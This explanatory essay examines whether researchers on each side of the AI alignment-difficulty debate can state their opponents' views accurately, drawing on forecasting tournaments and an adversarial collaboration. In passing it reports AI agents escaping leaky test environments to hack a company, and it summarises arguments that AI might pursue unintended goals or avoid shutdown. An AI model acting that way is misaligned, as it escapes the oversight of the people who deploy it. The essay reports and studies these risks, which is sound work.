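# Can AI researchers accurately state the views of those who disagree with them about alignment difficulty?

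## What it means to state an opponent's view accurately

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers shape a modern system's behaviour by training it on a vast amount of text and then rewarding some of its outputs over others. The resulting system may pursue the intended goal, or it may pursue a different one that looked the same during training. People who build AI, study it or forecast its risks disagree widely about how hard it is to rule out the second outcome, especially once systems become more capable than the people checking them. Some expect ordinary engineering to be enough, while others expect human extinction.

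AI researchers who disagree about alignment difficulty often complain that the other side misstates their position. If they are right, some of the dispute is about views that nobody holds, and new evidence about AI will not settle that part. Researchers can test whether each side can state the other's views accurately, but they first have to decide what counts as an accurate statement and whose views to use as the standard.

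### From ordinary engineering to expected extinction

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, is near the optimistic end. Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, LeCun blamed bad design, saying the agents did what people had asked of them inside test environments that leaked. 박 reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026) that LeCun told reporters in Seoul that October that AI development under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. He added that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

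Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a more guarded optimist. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Much of his confidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third judges the record. Models from late 2025 did much better on these audits than models from that spring. But Leike thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what present systems do, and he calls the problem unsolved for the stage when they no longer can. He plans to build a system that matches human alignment researchers, check it while people can still follow its work, and have it take on the harder problem.

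Evan Hubinger works at the same company and reads the present evidence in much the same way. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he calls most current models "pretty well aligned", but he is still very worried. He borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah that runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo moon programme, to P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks it is still quite possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo. People will have to oversee systems whose work is too complex for them to check, a problem he calls outer alignment. They will also have to make sure that systems behave well for the right reasons, so that the good behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check, which he calls inner alignment. Franzen reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that in September 2026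 Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares is president, expects current methods to fail. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote, says superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. It calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build such AI with anything like today's understanding. Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

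Forecasting studies sort people more coarsely. They call people *concerned* if they give a high probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover) and *skeptic* if they give a low one. Many skeptics worry about other risks from AI. For example, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls most extinction scenarios preposterous in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), whose subtitle begins "The dangers of AI are real".

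People also change their views. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. A critic who quoted the old figure accurately in December would have badly misstated his view by repeating it a month later.

### Five levels of accuracy

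A critic who claims to know an opponent's view might be able to state the opponent's probability estimate and arguments, convince believers in writing that the critic is one of them, predict how the opponent would answer a new question, or say what would change the opponent's mind. These tasks get harder in roughly that order, and a critic who can do one can't necessarily do the next.

A critic can often look up the probability an opponent gives, but must also state correctly what outcome it applies to and under what conditions. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast discussion, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind said that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks a runaway acceleration of AI research within three years is more than 50% likely. This matched Kokotajlo's own account. The host, however, had misstated the outcome Kokotajlo expects and left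 out a condition. He had introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, and Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control of AI in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

Most probabilities in this field come with qualifications like these. Hubinger's 10% is for extinction within ten years, and Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger rates the current risks as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's figure as 50%, but for some kind of disastrous outcome if developers proceed as fast as they can. Comparing the 10% with the 50% without these qualifications misreports both men's views.

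A critic can also report an opponent's probability estimate correctly but misstate the reasoning behind it. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, gives the blogger Scott Alexander's probability of extinction as between one in five and one in three, and links to Alexander's own posts. Two months earlier, Pinker had described the thinking behind doom scenarios as the belief that intelligence is a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to perfect omniscience. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument doesn't depend on this belief. He argued that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models is more intelligent than the last, and that at some point one will pass human level. Pinker could fairly say that he was describing doom scenarios in general, and perhaps somebody does hold the version with omniscience. But readers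 can't check a summary of "the other side's" arguments unless it says whose arguments they are.

Even a complete list of arguments would not let the critic pass for a believer. Hubinger begins by praising today's models, and says that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably pick Claude. A skeptic trying to write as Hubinger would, working from the concepts of outer and inner alignment, would naturally begin with alarm about those models. Believers notice what a writer concedes and what he doesn't bother to explain, and a list of arguments doesn't teach the critic what to concede or leave unexplained.

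Someone who can sound like an opponent may have learned little more than the opponent's phrases, and new questions can test for this. For example, a concerned researcher could have been asked in June 2026 how LeCun would react if AI agents got out of a test environment and hacked a company. A researcher who thought LeCun's optimism meant he believed such things cannot happen would have expected him to be shaken. When it did happen, he had "zero concerns" and called it "totally preventable", as one would expect from someone who sees safety as a matter of competent design. Matuschak describes a simple way to score such predictions in *Ideological Turing test*: both parties fill in the same survey of their views, and then each guesses the other's answers.

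Someone who guesses an opponent's views well may still not know which belief the others depend on. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute. One crux for Erdil and Kokotajlo is whether AI systems could speed up AI research enormously with a fixed amount of computing power. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

Hubinger's cruxes are unusually easy to find because he has published his estimates and his reasons for revising them. Early in 2024 he set out three routes to catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 he had cut his estimate for one of them, that training on text alone would produce a misaligned agent, from 5–10% to 1–5%, because much larger models still behaved like predictors of text. His biggest worry, at 20–25%, had been training by reward on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. He kept that worry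 because developers had done little training of that sort. He has therefore already taken into account the evidence a critic would offer by pointing to another well-behaved chatbot.

One weakness of using cruxes as a test is that answers are checked against the opponent's own forecast of what would persuade them, and people can be wrong about that.

### Restating a view to its holder's satisfaction

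The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers one standard in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, in a passage that Farnam Street's *How Charitable are you Supposed to be* reprints. He says a critic should first restate an opponent's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the opponent thanks the critic and wishes to have put it that way. The critic should then list points of agreement and mention anything learned from the opponent before raising any objection. Dennett credits these rules to Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist, and offers them as an antidote to caricature. He writes that critics who feel sure an opponent must be confused somewhere tend to read uncharitably and end up with an easy target that has little to do with the real issue.

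Rapoport's first rule is demanding. Dennett, in *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, concedes that a critic can't always get the opponent's thanks. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, writes that participants in scientific and philosophical debates almost never follow the rule, and that in many cases it may not be worth the effort.

Dennett's rule is valuable because it makes the person described the judge. But it requires slightly more than accuracy. A target who says "I wish I'd thought of putting it that way" has received an improved version of their view, which may no longer be quite what they think. A *steelman* is the strongest version of a view that a critic can build. It is the opposite of a *straw man*, a distorted version that is easier to refute than the real one, but it can be just as far from what the opponent thinks.

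Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. Transformer quotes his argument that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because new models cost so much and improve so smoothly that none will gain a decisive advantage. A concerned researcher who finds this the best case for optimism might attribute it to LeCun. LeCun does agree that progress is gradual, but in Seoul he relied on safety standards and on the limits of current AI, which he said mostly replays knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. The steelman would be a good argument, and it might help the researcher work out who is right about alignment. But it would misreport LeCun's view, so it is no evidence that the researcher knows what he thinks.

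### Caplan's test

In the *ideological Turing test*, a crowd, rather than the person described, judges whether a description is accurate. The economist Paul Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on Econlib (2011) that anyone could check this. He named his test after Alan Turing's, in which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it and with a human cannot tell them apart. Caplan proposed to join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was not a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, arguing that economists learn Krugman's worldview as part of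 the curriculum, while Krugman would have to learn the libertarian one in his spare time.

Readers promptly accused Caplan's side of misstating Krugman. One commenter pointed out that Caplan had cut the words "In my experience" from the quotation. *On all this Krugman Hubub* (2011) objected that Krugman had compared liberals with conservatives and made no claim about libertarians.

Caplan wanted believers as judges, and the choice matters. Another of his commenters suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it much easier to fool liberals than conservatives. The forum LessWrong defines the test in terms of "outside observers", who may miss mistakes that a believer would catch. EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test* defines it as stating a view as clearly and persuasively as its proponents do. Most believers are not especially clear or persuasive, so an impostor who argues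 better than they do could meet that standard and still stand out in the chat room.

The judges also must not know who wrote each essay, because a judge who knows that a skeptic wrote it will find skepticism in it. When readers made some first attempts in June 2011, they signed their pieces, and a commenter on Econlib objected that the assessments would be biased because everybody knew roughly what each writer really believed.

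The five real liberals in Caplan's design give the votes a baseline. A voter who guesses at random among the six people picks Caplan about 17% of the time. If about 17% of voters pick him, they cannot tell him from the others, and if 60% do, he has failed. Suppose the organisers instead leave out the real liberals and ask judges whether Caplan sounds like one, and 60% say yes. That score is good if real liberals also get 60% and poor if they get 95%, so the organisers can't interpret it without testing real liberals too.

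Researchers who study disagreement about AI risk have mostly worked with forecasts and written summaries instead of chat rooms. Some have used *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study in which opponents settle in advance how to state and test their dispute. In one from 2023, concerned and skeptical participants summarised each other's views. Many of the skeptics in this research are *superforecasters*, generalists selected for their record of accurate short-range predictions. That record is a reason to take their forecasts of events seriously, but explaining what an alignment researcher believes, and why, is a different skill that they may or may not have.

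## A forecasting tournament that asked people to predict each other's estimates

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts, how likely AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats were to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. It also paid them to predict other participants' answers. Superforecasters and experts had to predict each other's estimates, which tested whether each group knew what the other thought.

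### Four months of paid argument

The experts came from universities, companies and think tanks, and only some worked on AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

Ezra Karger, the economist who led the study, describes its four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other directly. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. At every stage, participants also explained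 their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for harms ranging from annoyance to extinction. In the tournament, a *catastrophe* meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Other studies classify people as concerned or skeptical based on existential catastrophe, which is far more severe.

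### How reciprocal scoring works

For questions about the next few years, the organisers set money aside and promised to pay for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. A prize paid in 2100 would give forecasters little reason to work harder now, so for the long-run questions the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two groups that cannot see each other's answers. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organiser pays more the smaller the squared difference between the prediction and that median. Forecasters can learn how they did "in days, not decades" (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022).

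The inventors wanted the method to bring out people's honest views about the world. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. She loses α times the squared distance between her answer and the truth, and π times the squared distance between her answer and the others' average. Her best answer is then a weighted average:

answer = (α × her own estimate + π × what she expects others to say) ÷ (α + π)

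In the model, everybody's evidence is centred on the truth. A forecaster therefore has no reason to expect the others' estimates to be higher or lower than her own, so both terms in the formula are equal and she reports what she believes.

The inventors tested this on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win a prize for forecasts close to the truth, another could win one for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the truth group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the control group. The panel group did slightly worse than the truth group on a second measure, which covered the whole range of values people thought possible.

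The argument for honesty fails when forecasters know that the other group sees things differently. Suppose an AI expert puts the chance of extinction at 10% and is sure that superforecasters will say 0.4%. If she cares only about the prize, she should answer 0.4%, which shows that she knows what superforecasters think but reveals nothing about her own view. Karger and colleagues recognized that forecasters might adjust their answers if they expected others to be biased, but argued that nobody would expect bias from a group with strong track records. That is plausible for oil prices, but AI experts who disagreed with superforecasters about extinction by a factor of about ten presumably thought the superforecasters were wrong.

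The tournament got around the difficulty by asking participants for three numbers on each long-run question: their own forecast, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts in the field would say. Participants could earn money for the two predictions but not for their own forecast. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the predictions would show who was best at understanding what other groups think.

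Everybody predicted both camps' estimates, so participants' accuracy about their own camp serves as a baseline, as real liberals do in Caplan's test. A superforecaster who misses both the experts' median and the superforecasters' own median by a factor of three is bad at guessing medians, but may understand the experts perfectly well. The timing of a guess also matters, because participants relied on what they already knew in the first stage but had read other people's numbers for months by the fourth.

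Even a perfect score would show only that a participant knew the other camp's probability, not the reasons behind it.

### How far apart the camps were

The medians that participants were trying to predict were very different for AI. The table gives the figures for 2100 from Karger's interview, except for the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe, which comes from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The last column compares *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

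| AI-caused outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, first stage | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Extinction, end | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Catastrophe, end | 12% | 2.1% | 9.9 | 6.4 |

The gap on extinction halved in percentage points, mostly because the experts' median fell. In odds it shrank by only about a third, because the superforecasters' figure fell too. Karger put little weight on the change, which he said might reflect either persuasion or the news at the time, when more people were paying attention to AI safety. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the dropout rate as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the more worried experts dropped out more often, the experts' median could have fallen without anybody changing their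 mind.

These medians are an imperfect measure of views about alignment difficulty. According to Karger, the AI discussions centered on whether developers could align AI systems with human values, how fast AI would progress, and whether people would choose to deploy dangerous systems. A superforecaster could think alignment very hard and still give a low estimate because he expected regulators to keep such systems out of use. An expert who predicted that estimate correctly but took it as a sign of confidence in alignment would misunderstand the superforecaster's view.

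AI experts and superforecasters disagreed less about how fast AI would advance than about its effects. Asked when a single AI system would pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test, the experts gave a median of 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave less than 3%.

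That 25% is also an uncertain measure of the experts' view. Hadshar reports it as the median of just five AI experts. When the institute asked the same question in a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts answered and their median was 5%. A superforecaster who had guessed 5% would have matched the survey median exactly but missed the five-expert median by a factor of six in odds.

### Scoring a guess about a small probability

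Suppose three participants predict the superforecasters' final median forecast for extinction caused by AI, which was 0.38%. Ann guesses 1%, Ben guesses 0.01% and Cal guesses 0.5%. In percentage points, Ann is off by 0.62, Ben by 0.37 and Cal by 0.12. Ben therefore beats Ann, and he would also beat her under the squared distance used in the 2021 paper.

But Ben thinks superforecasters put the chance of extinction at one in 10,000, when they put it at about one in 260. He is off by a factor of 38 in odds, while Ann is off by a factor of about 2.6. Ann has understood that superforecasters think extinction is unlikely but well worth considering. Ben has missed this, but his mistake looks small in percentage points because all the numbers are close to zero. The same 0.62 points would hardly matter higher up the scale. Someone who guessed 12.62% when the experts put the chance of catastrophe at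 12% would be off by a factor of only 1.06.

When probabilities are small, dividing one percentage by the other gives almost the same answer as dividing the odds, but this isn't true near certainty. Someone who says 99% has ten times as much doubt as someone who says 99.9%. The ratio of their odds reflects that difference, even though their percentages are almost equal.

Odds are better than percentage points for testing whether people know their opponents' views, because such a test should separate "unlikely" from "practically impossible". Percentage points still matter for some decisions. Karger's example is a government that wants to keep a risk below 5% and so cares a great deal whether the true figure is 12% or 2%.

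Even when estimates are expressed as odds, a participant who wrongly guessed the superforecasters' or experts' figures may have understood their opinion but misjudged how they would put it into numbers. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. It then showed them a list of rare events with their true probabilities, and their median fell to one in 30 million. Some people in a follow-up picked the lowest number on the list. Karger suspects that many people who want to say something is very unlikely have no firm idea which small number to use. Superforecasters and experts have more practice with probabilities, but the institute had not repeated the experiment on them by the time of the interview.

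### What the guesses showed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. According to the organisers' announcement of the tournament, the participants best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

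The results do not show that skeptics understand the concerned better than the concerned understand skeptics, because people who know nothing about the other camp may guess that its members think as they do. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at 25%, and each gives their own number as their guess for both camps. The person at 1% is off by a factor of about three for the experts and 2.6 for the superforecasters, while the person at 25% is off by factors of about 11 and 87. Neither has any insight into what others think, but the person at 1% scores far better because both medians happened to be low.

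Comparing people's guesses about others' estimates with their own forecasts would help separate knowledge from luck. A superforecaster who believes 0.4% could correctly predict 0.4% for his own camp by repeating his own forecast, without knowing anything about the others, but a concerned expert who believes 25% must know something about superforecasters to correctly predict that they will say 0.4%.

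If the most worried participants guessed that others' estimates fell between those people's actual estimates and their own, they underestimated the disagreement. This is the opposite of false polarization, the tendency to overestimate how far apart two groups are. A concerned researcher who makes this mistake may spend little time on the basic case for AI risk, believing that the listener already accepts most of it.

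### Why so few people changed their minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the full report on the tournament, calls the participants' failure to converge its most puzzling scientific question. Participants had a financial reason to persuade each other and months to do it.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the superforecasters had not absorbed the case for AI risk. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, thought the experts were unprepared to explain it. Both could be right, since the superforecasters would have struggled to absorb arguments that nobody had explained to them.

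Some of what Karger saw supports the critics. In some exchanges, an expert would base a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own estimates of existential risks. A superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the two would get no further. The objection to deferring to Ord was fair, but the superforecaster had learned nothing about why Ord or the expert was worried. In other threads, though, someone pointed out an overlooked fact and the other person revised their forecast.

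The format did not help participants learn how their opponents thought. In comments under the institute's announcement, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details of his own forecast. His teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and he found their hasty notes hard to read. Another had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted he had ever done so in a comment thread, and he kept wanting to set up calls. These are the memories of a few people who chose to comment.

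The teams' written summaries are some evidence against the critics. Each team had to give the main arguments behind its members' forecasts, and the passages Hadshar quotes include arguments for both fast and slow AI progress. Teams mentioned the rapid improvement of language models and the hypothesis that larger models would be enough without new theory. They also mentioned 75 years of over-optimistic predictions and the view that deep learning was a dead end. One team even warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

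So the arguments about progress were at least written down. But a worried member of the team may have written the sentences expressing concern, and the skeptics may have left them in without being able to reproduce the arguments themselves. The passages are also about how soon powerful AI will arrive, so a superforecaster could know all of them and still not know why someone like Hubinger thinks a well-behaved system might be behaving well for the wrong reasons.

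Karger concluded that people with strong beliefs are hard to persuade. He acknowledged that the organisers had not guided the disagreements or required anybody to meet, and the institute later ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 participants to test whether closer engagement would help. If the critics were right, participants who came to understand each other should have moved closer together, so if they stayed apart, misunderstanding had probably not caused their disagreement.

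### Being right about AI and being right about opponents

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and both camps had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their probabilities with the outcomes on four measures of that progress. Three are benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MATH for mathematics, MMLU for knowledge of many subjects, and QuALITY for understanding long texts.

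| What happened | AI experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but they still thought each result less likely than not. Four questions are few, and these are closely related, since a forecaster who underestimated language models in general would tend to get all of them wrong. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two camps were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both camps did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change.

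The AI results don't settle whose extinction estimates are right, because the institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their long-run estimates of risk. The most accurate quarter were no more or less worried than the rest. This makes sense if the dispute is mainly about what powerful AI would do. Two people can expect an AI system to get the same score on a mathematics test and still disagree about whether a system with that score would pursue its developers' goals.

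Being right about AI also doesn't mean that a forecaster is right about what opponents think. An expert who correctly expected rapid progress might have assumed that superforecasters expected it too. A superforecaster who was badly wrong about the Olympiad could have known exactly what the experts thought and disagreed with them. The institute is testing whether skill at predicting others' forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range judgement. It may be, on questions where the group being predicted is roughly right. But someone who predicted in 2022 that superforecasters would give the Olympiad result about a 2% chance would have understood superforecasters very well, and would have been badly wrong about AI if they had adopted that estimate.

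## An adversarial collaboration in which each side summarised the other

The 2022 tournament tested how well participants could guess each other's numbers, but not whether they knew the reasons behind them. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study that covered those reasons. The researchers put 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants in touch for eight weeks, had them summarise each other's views, and asked what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues concluded in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well but still disagreed. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

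The forecasts leave no doubt that the disagreement continued. The evidence that the groups understood each other is weaker.

### Who took part and what they did

The skeptics came from the 2022 tournament, where each had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The researchers picked people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts.

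For the other group, the researchers sought people who were likely to give an estimate above 10% and could present the concerned case clearly. They began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

The skeptics prepared more than the concerned group. The researchers asked them to read *Most Important Century*, a series by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question AI risk experts. The concerned group had no comparable set of skeptical readings. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

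Most of the discussion took place on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one member of the other group. The researchers asked the two to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Researchers moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. The calls came close to Dennett's standard, because the person whose views were being summarised could object. But Rosenberg and colleagues rely mainly on a survey at the end, in which they asked everyone for the three best arguments each side had put forward.

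### The four lists

The researchers sorted the survey answers under headings. This produced two lists for each group, one of its arguments for its own view and one of its version of the other group's arguments. The tables below paraphrase the headings and put similar ones side by side.

| Skeptics' own arguments for low risk | Concerned participants' version |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong quickly for humanity to die out by 2100 | Several things, many of them unprecedented, would all have to go wrong |
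| Killing everyone is hard, and many people could survive | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people is not |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | The case for risk is mostly theory, with little evidence |
| People will probably solve the problems of alignment and control | People may be able to stop dangerous AI, as they have controlled other technologies |
| There is too little evidence that AIs will want to harm many people | No matching heading |
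| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | No matching heading |

The lists for high risk use two technical terms. A *base rate* is how often something has happened in similar past cases. *Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

| Concerned participants' own arguments for high risk | Skeptics' version |
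|---|---|
| Survival requires many things to go right, and many of them look unlikely | No matching heading |
| Base rates are hard to use for transformative technologies | Base rates are hard to use for unprecedented situations |
| Progress is fast and on a steep path | Progress has been very fast, often faster than forecast |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
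| Alignment is hard, and nobody knows how to solve it | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Short-term incentives may make AI companies and others careless | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| No matching heading | Powerful technology that people understand poorly is inherently risky |
| Much less common among their answers | Extremely dangerous possibilities call for great caution even if they are unlikely |

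The concerned group's summary matched four of the skeptics' six headings, one of them loosely. The skeptics' summary matched five of the concerned group's six and added two arguments of their own. This is a simple tally that Rosenberg and colleagues did not make themselves. A difference of one heading is no reason to think that skeptics understand their opponents better, especially since they had spent more than twice as long on the project.

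### What the missing headings mean

Rosenberg and colleagues gave the participants aliases, with names beginning with A to K for skeptics and P to Z for concerned participants. Readers can therefore follow individual answers, some of which contain the points missing from the pooled lists.

The claim that 2100 is too soon is one example. Quentin, a concerned participant, said the skeptics' most interesting point was the delay caused by having to integrate AI into the economy. Zoe wrote that selling AI technology and integrating it is much harder than building laboratory demonstrations. The researchers quote both answers in a later chapter about timelines. They also quote Vincent's remark that the necessary economic growth would be far beyond anything seen before, once to illustrate the complaint about theory and once to illustrate the view that large changes take a long time. If they had sorted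 the answers differently, they could have given this claim the heading it lacks.

Some concerned participants also came close to the point about what AIs will want. Zoe wrote that killing everyone probably requires an AI that "actively wants" to do it, and Yael wrote that there may be no point in doing so. The researchers classified both answers under the difficulty of killing everyone. But the skeptic Dean doubted that AIs would be hostile because he expected the way people develop them to make them neutral or friendly. None of the concerned participants' quoted summaries includes this more specific reason.

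The pooled list omits the point about timing, which is a serious gap because much of the disagreement is about when things will happen. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The researchers also asked about a set of very bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The groups gave similar chances of at least one of these happening within a thousand years, but expected them in different centuries.

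| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Most of the skeptics in this group did not expect AI to stay weak or harmless, and a concerned researcher who thought they did would have misunderstood them. James, a skeptic, told Stella on a call that his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

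The skeptics' list lacks the argument that survival requires many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study called this omission notable. The researchers support the heading for this argument with only one survey answer, Yael's "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". But other concerned participants had made the same point during the project. Wesley told the skeptic Blake on a call that humans survived in very few of the many ways things could go.

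Teshi, another concerned participant, explained how this leads the two groups to such different numbers. Skeptics ask what would have to happen for humanity to die out, and multiply the probabilities. If extinction takes four steps and each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is about 6%. Concerned participants ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. If survival takes four steps with the same chances, the chance of survival is about 6% and the chance of extinction is about 94%. Teshi called the first style of reasoning "default-success" and the second "default-failure".

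A skeptic who does not know about the second style can list every other argument on the concerned side and still find the conclusion baffling. They would see hard alignment, careless companies and fast progress as steps on the way to extinction, with each added step making extinction seem less likely. Teshi instead sees solving alignment and restraining the companies as things people must do to survive.

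Each group therefore thought the other's hopes or fears would come true only if a long series of events happened. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the concerned group as more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Wesley might not have accepted that description, since he thought the basic case was simple: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

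The skeptics also attributed an argument for caution to the concerned side. Claire wrote that people should plan for the worst because nobody knows what advanced AI could do. That argument is a reason to take even a small risk seriously, which several skeptics themselves did. Gus, for example, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% has little need for such an argument. Claire may have steelmanned the concerned side by giving it the argument she found easiest to accept.

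### The arguments about alignment

The headings about alignment look similar, but the answers under them match less well. Three of the concerned participants' own answers were little more than assertions, such as Ume's "Alignment is really hard for many reasons". Two others gave reasons. Riley argued that only a "very narrow and delicate target" of goals includes keeping human civilisation going, so a system that misses it will almost certainly not favour human survival. Stella pointed out that many very competent people had made very limited progress on the technical problems.

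The skeptics stated the conclusion but gave neither reason for it. Ike wrote that it is difficult to get AI to behave in ways aligned with humans, and Ash wrote that ensuring safety would be hard. Kim wrote "unsolved/unsolvable", a stronger claim than any the researchers quote from the concerned side. None of the skeptics mentioned Stella's argument on the forum that a system trained on human data might copy human behaviour without copying the processes that produce it, and so behave in unintended ways in new situations. This is close to what Hubinger calls inner alignment. A survey that asks for three arguments leaves little room for such detail, so the skeptics may have known more than they wrote.

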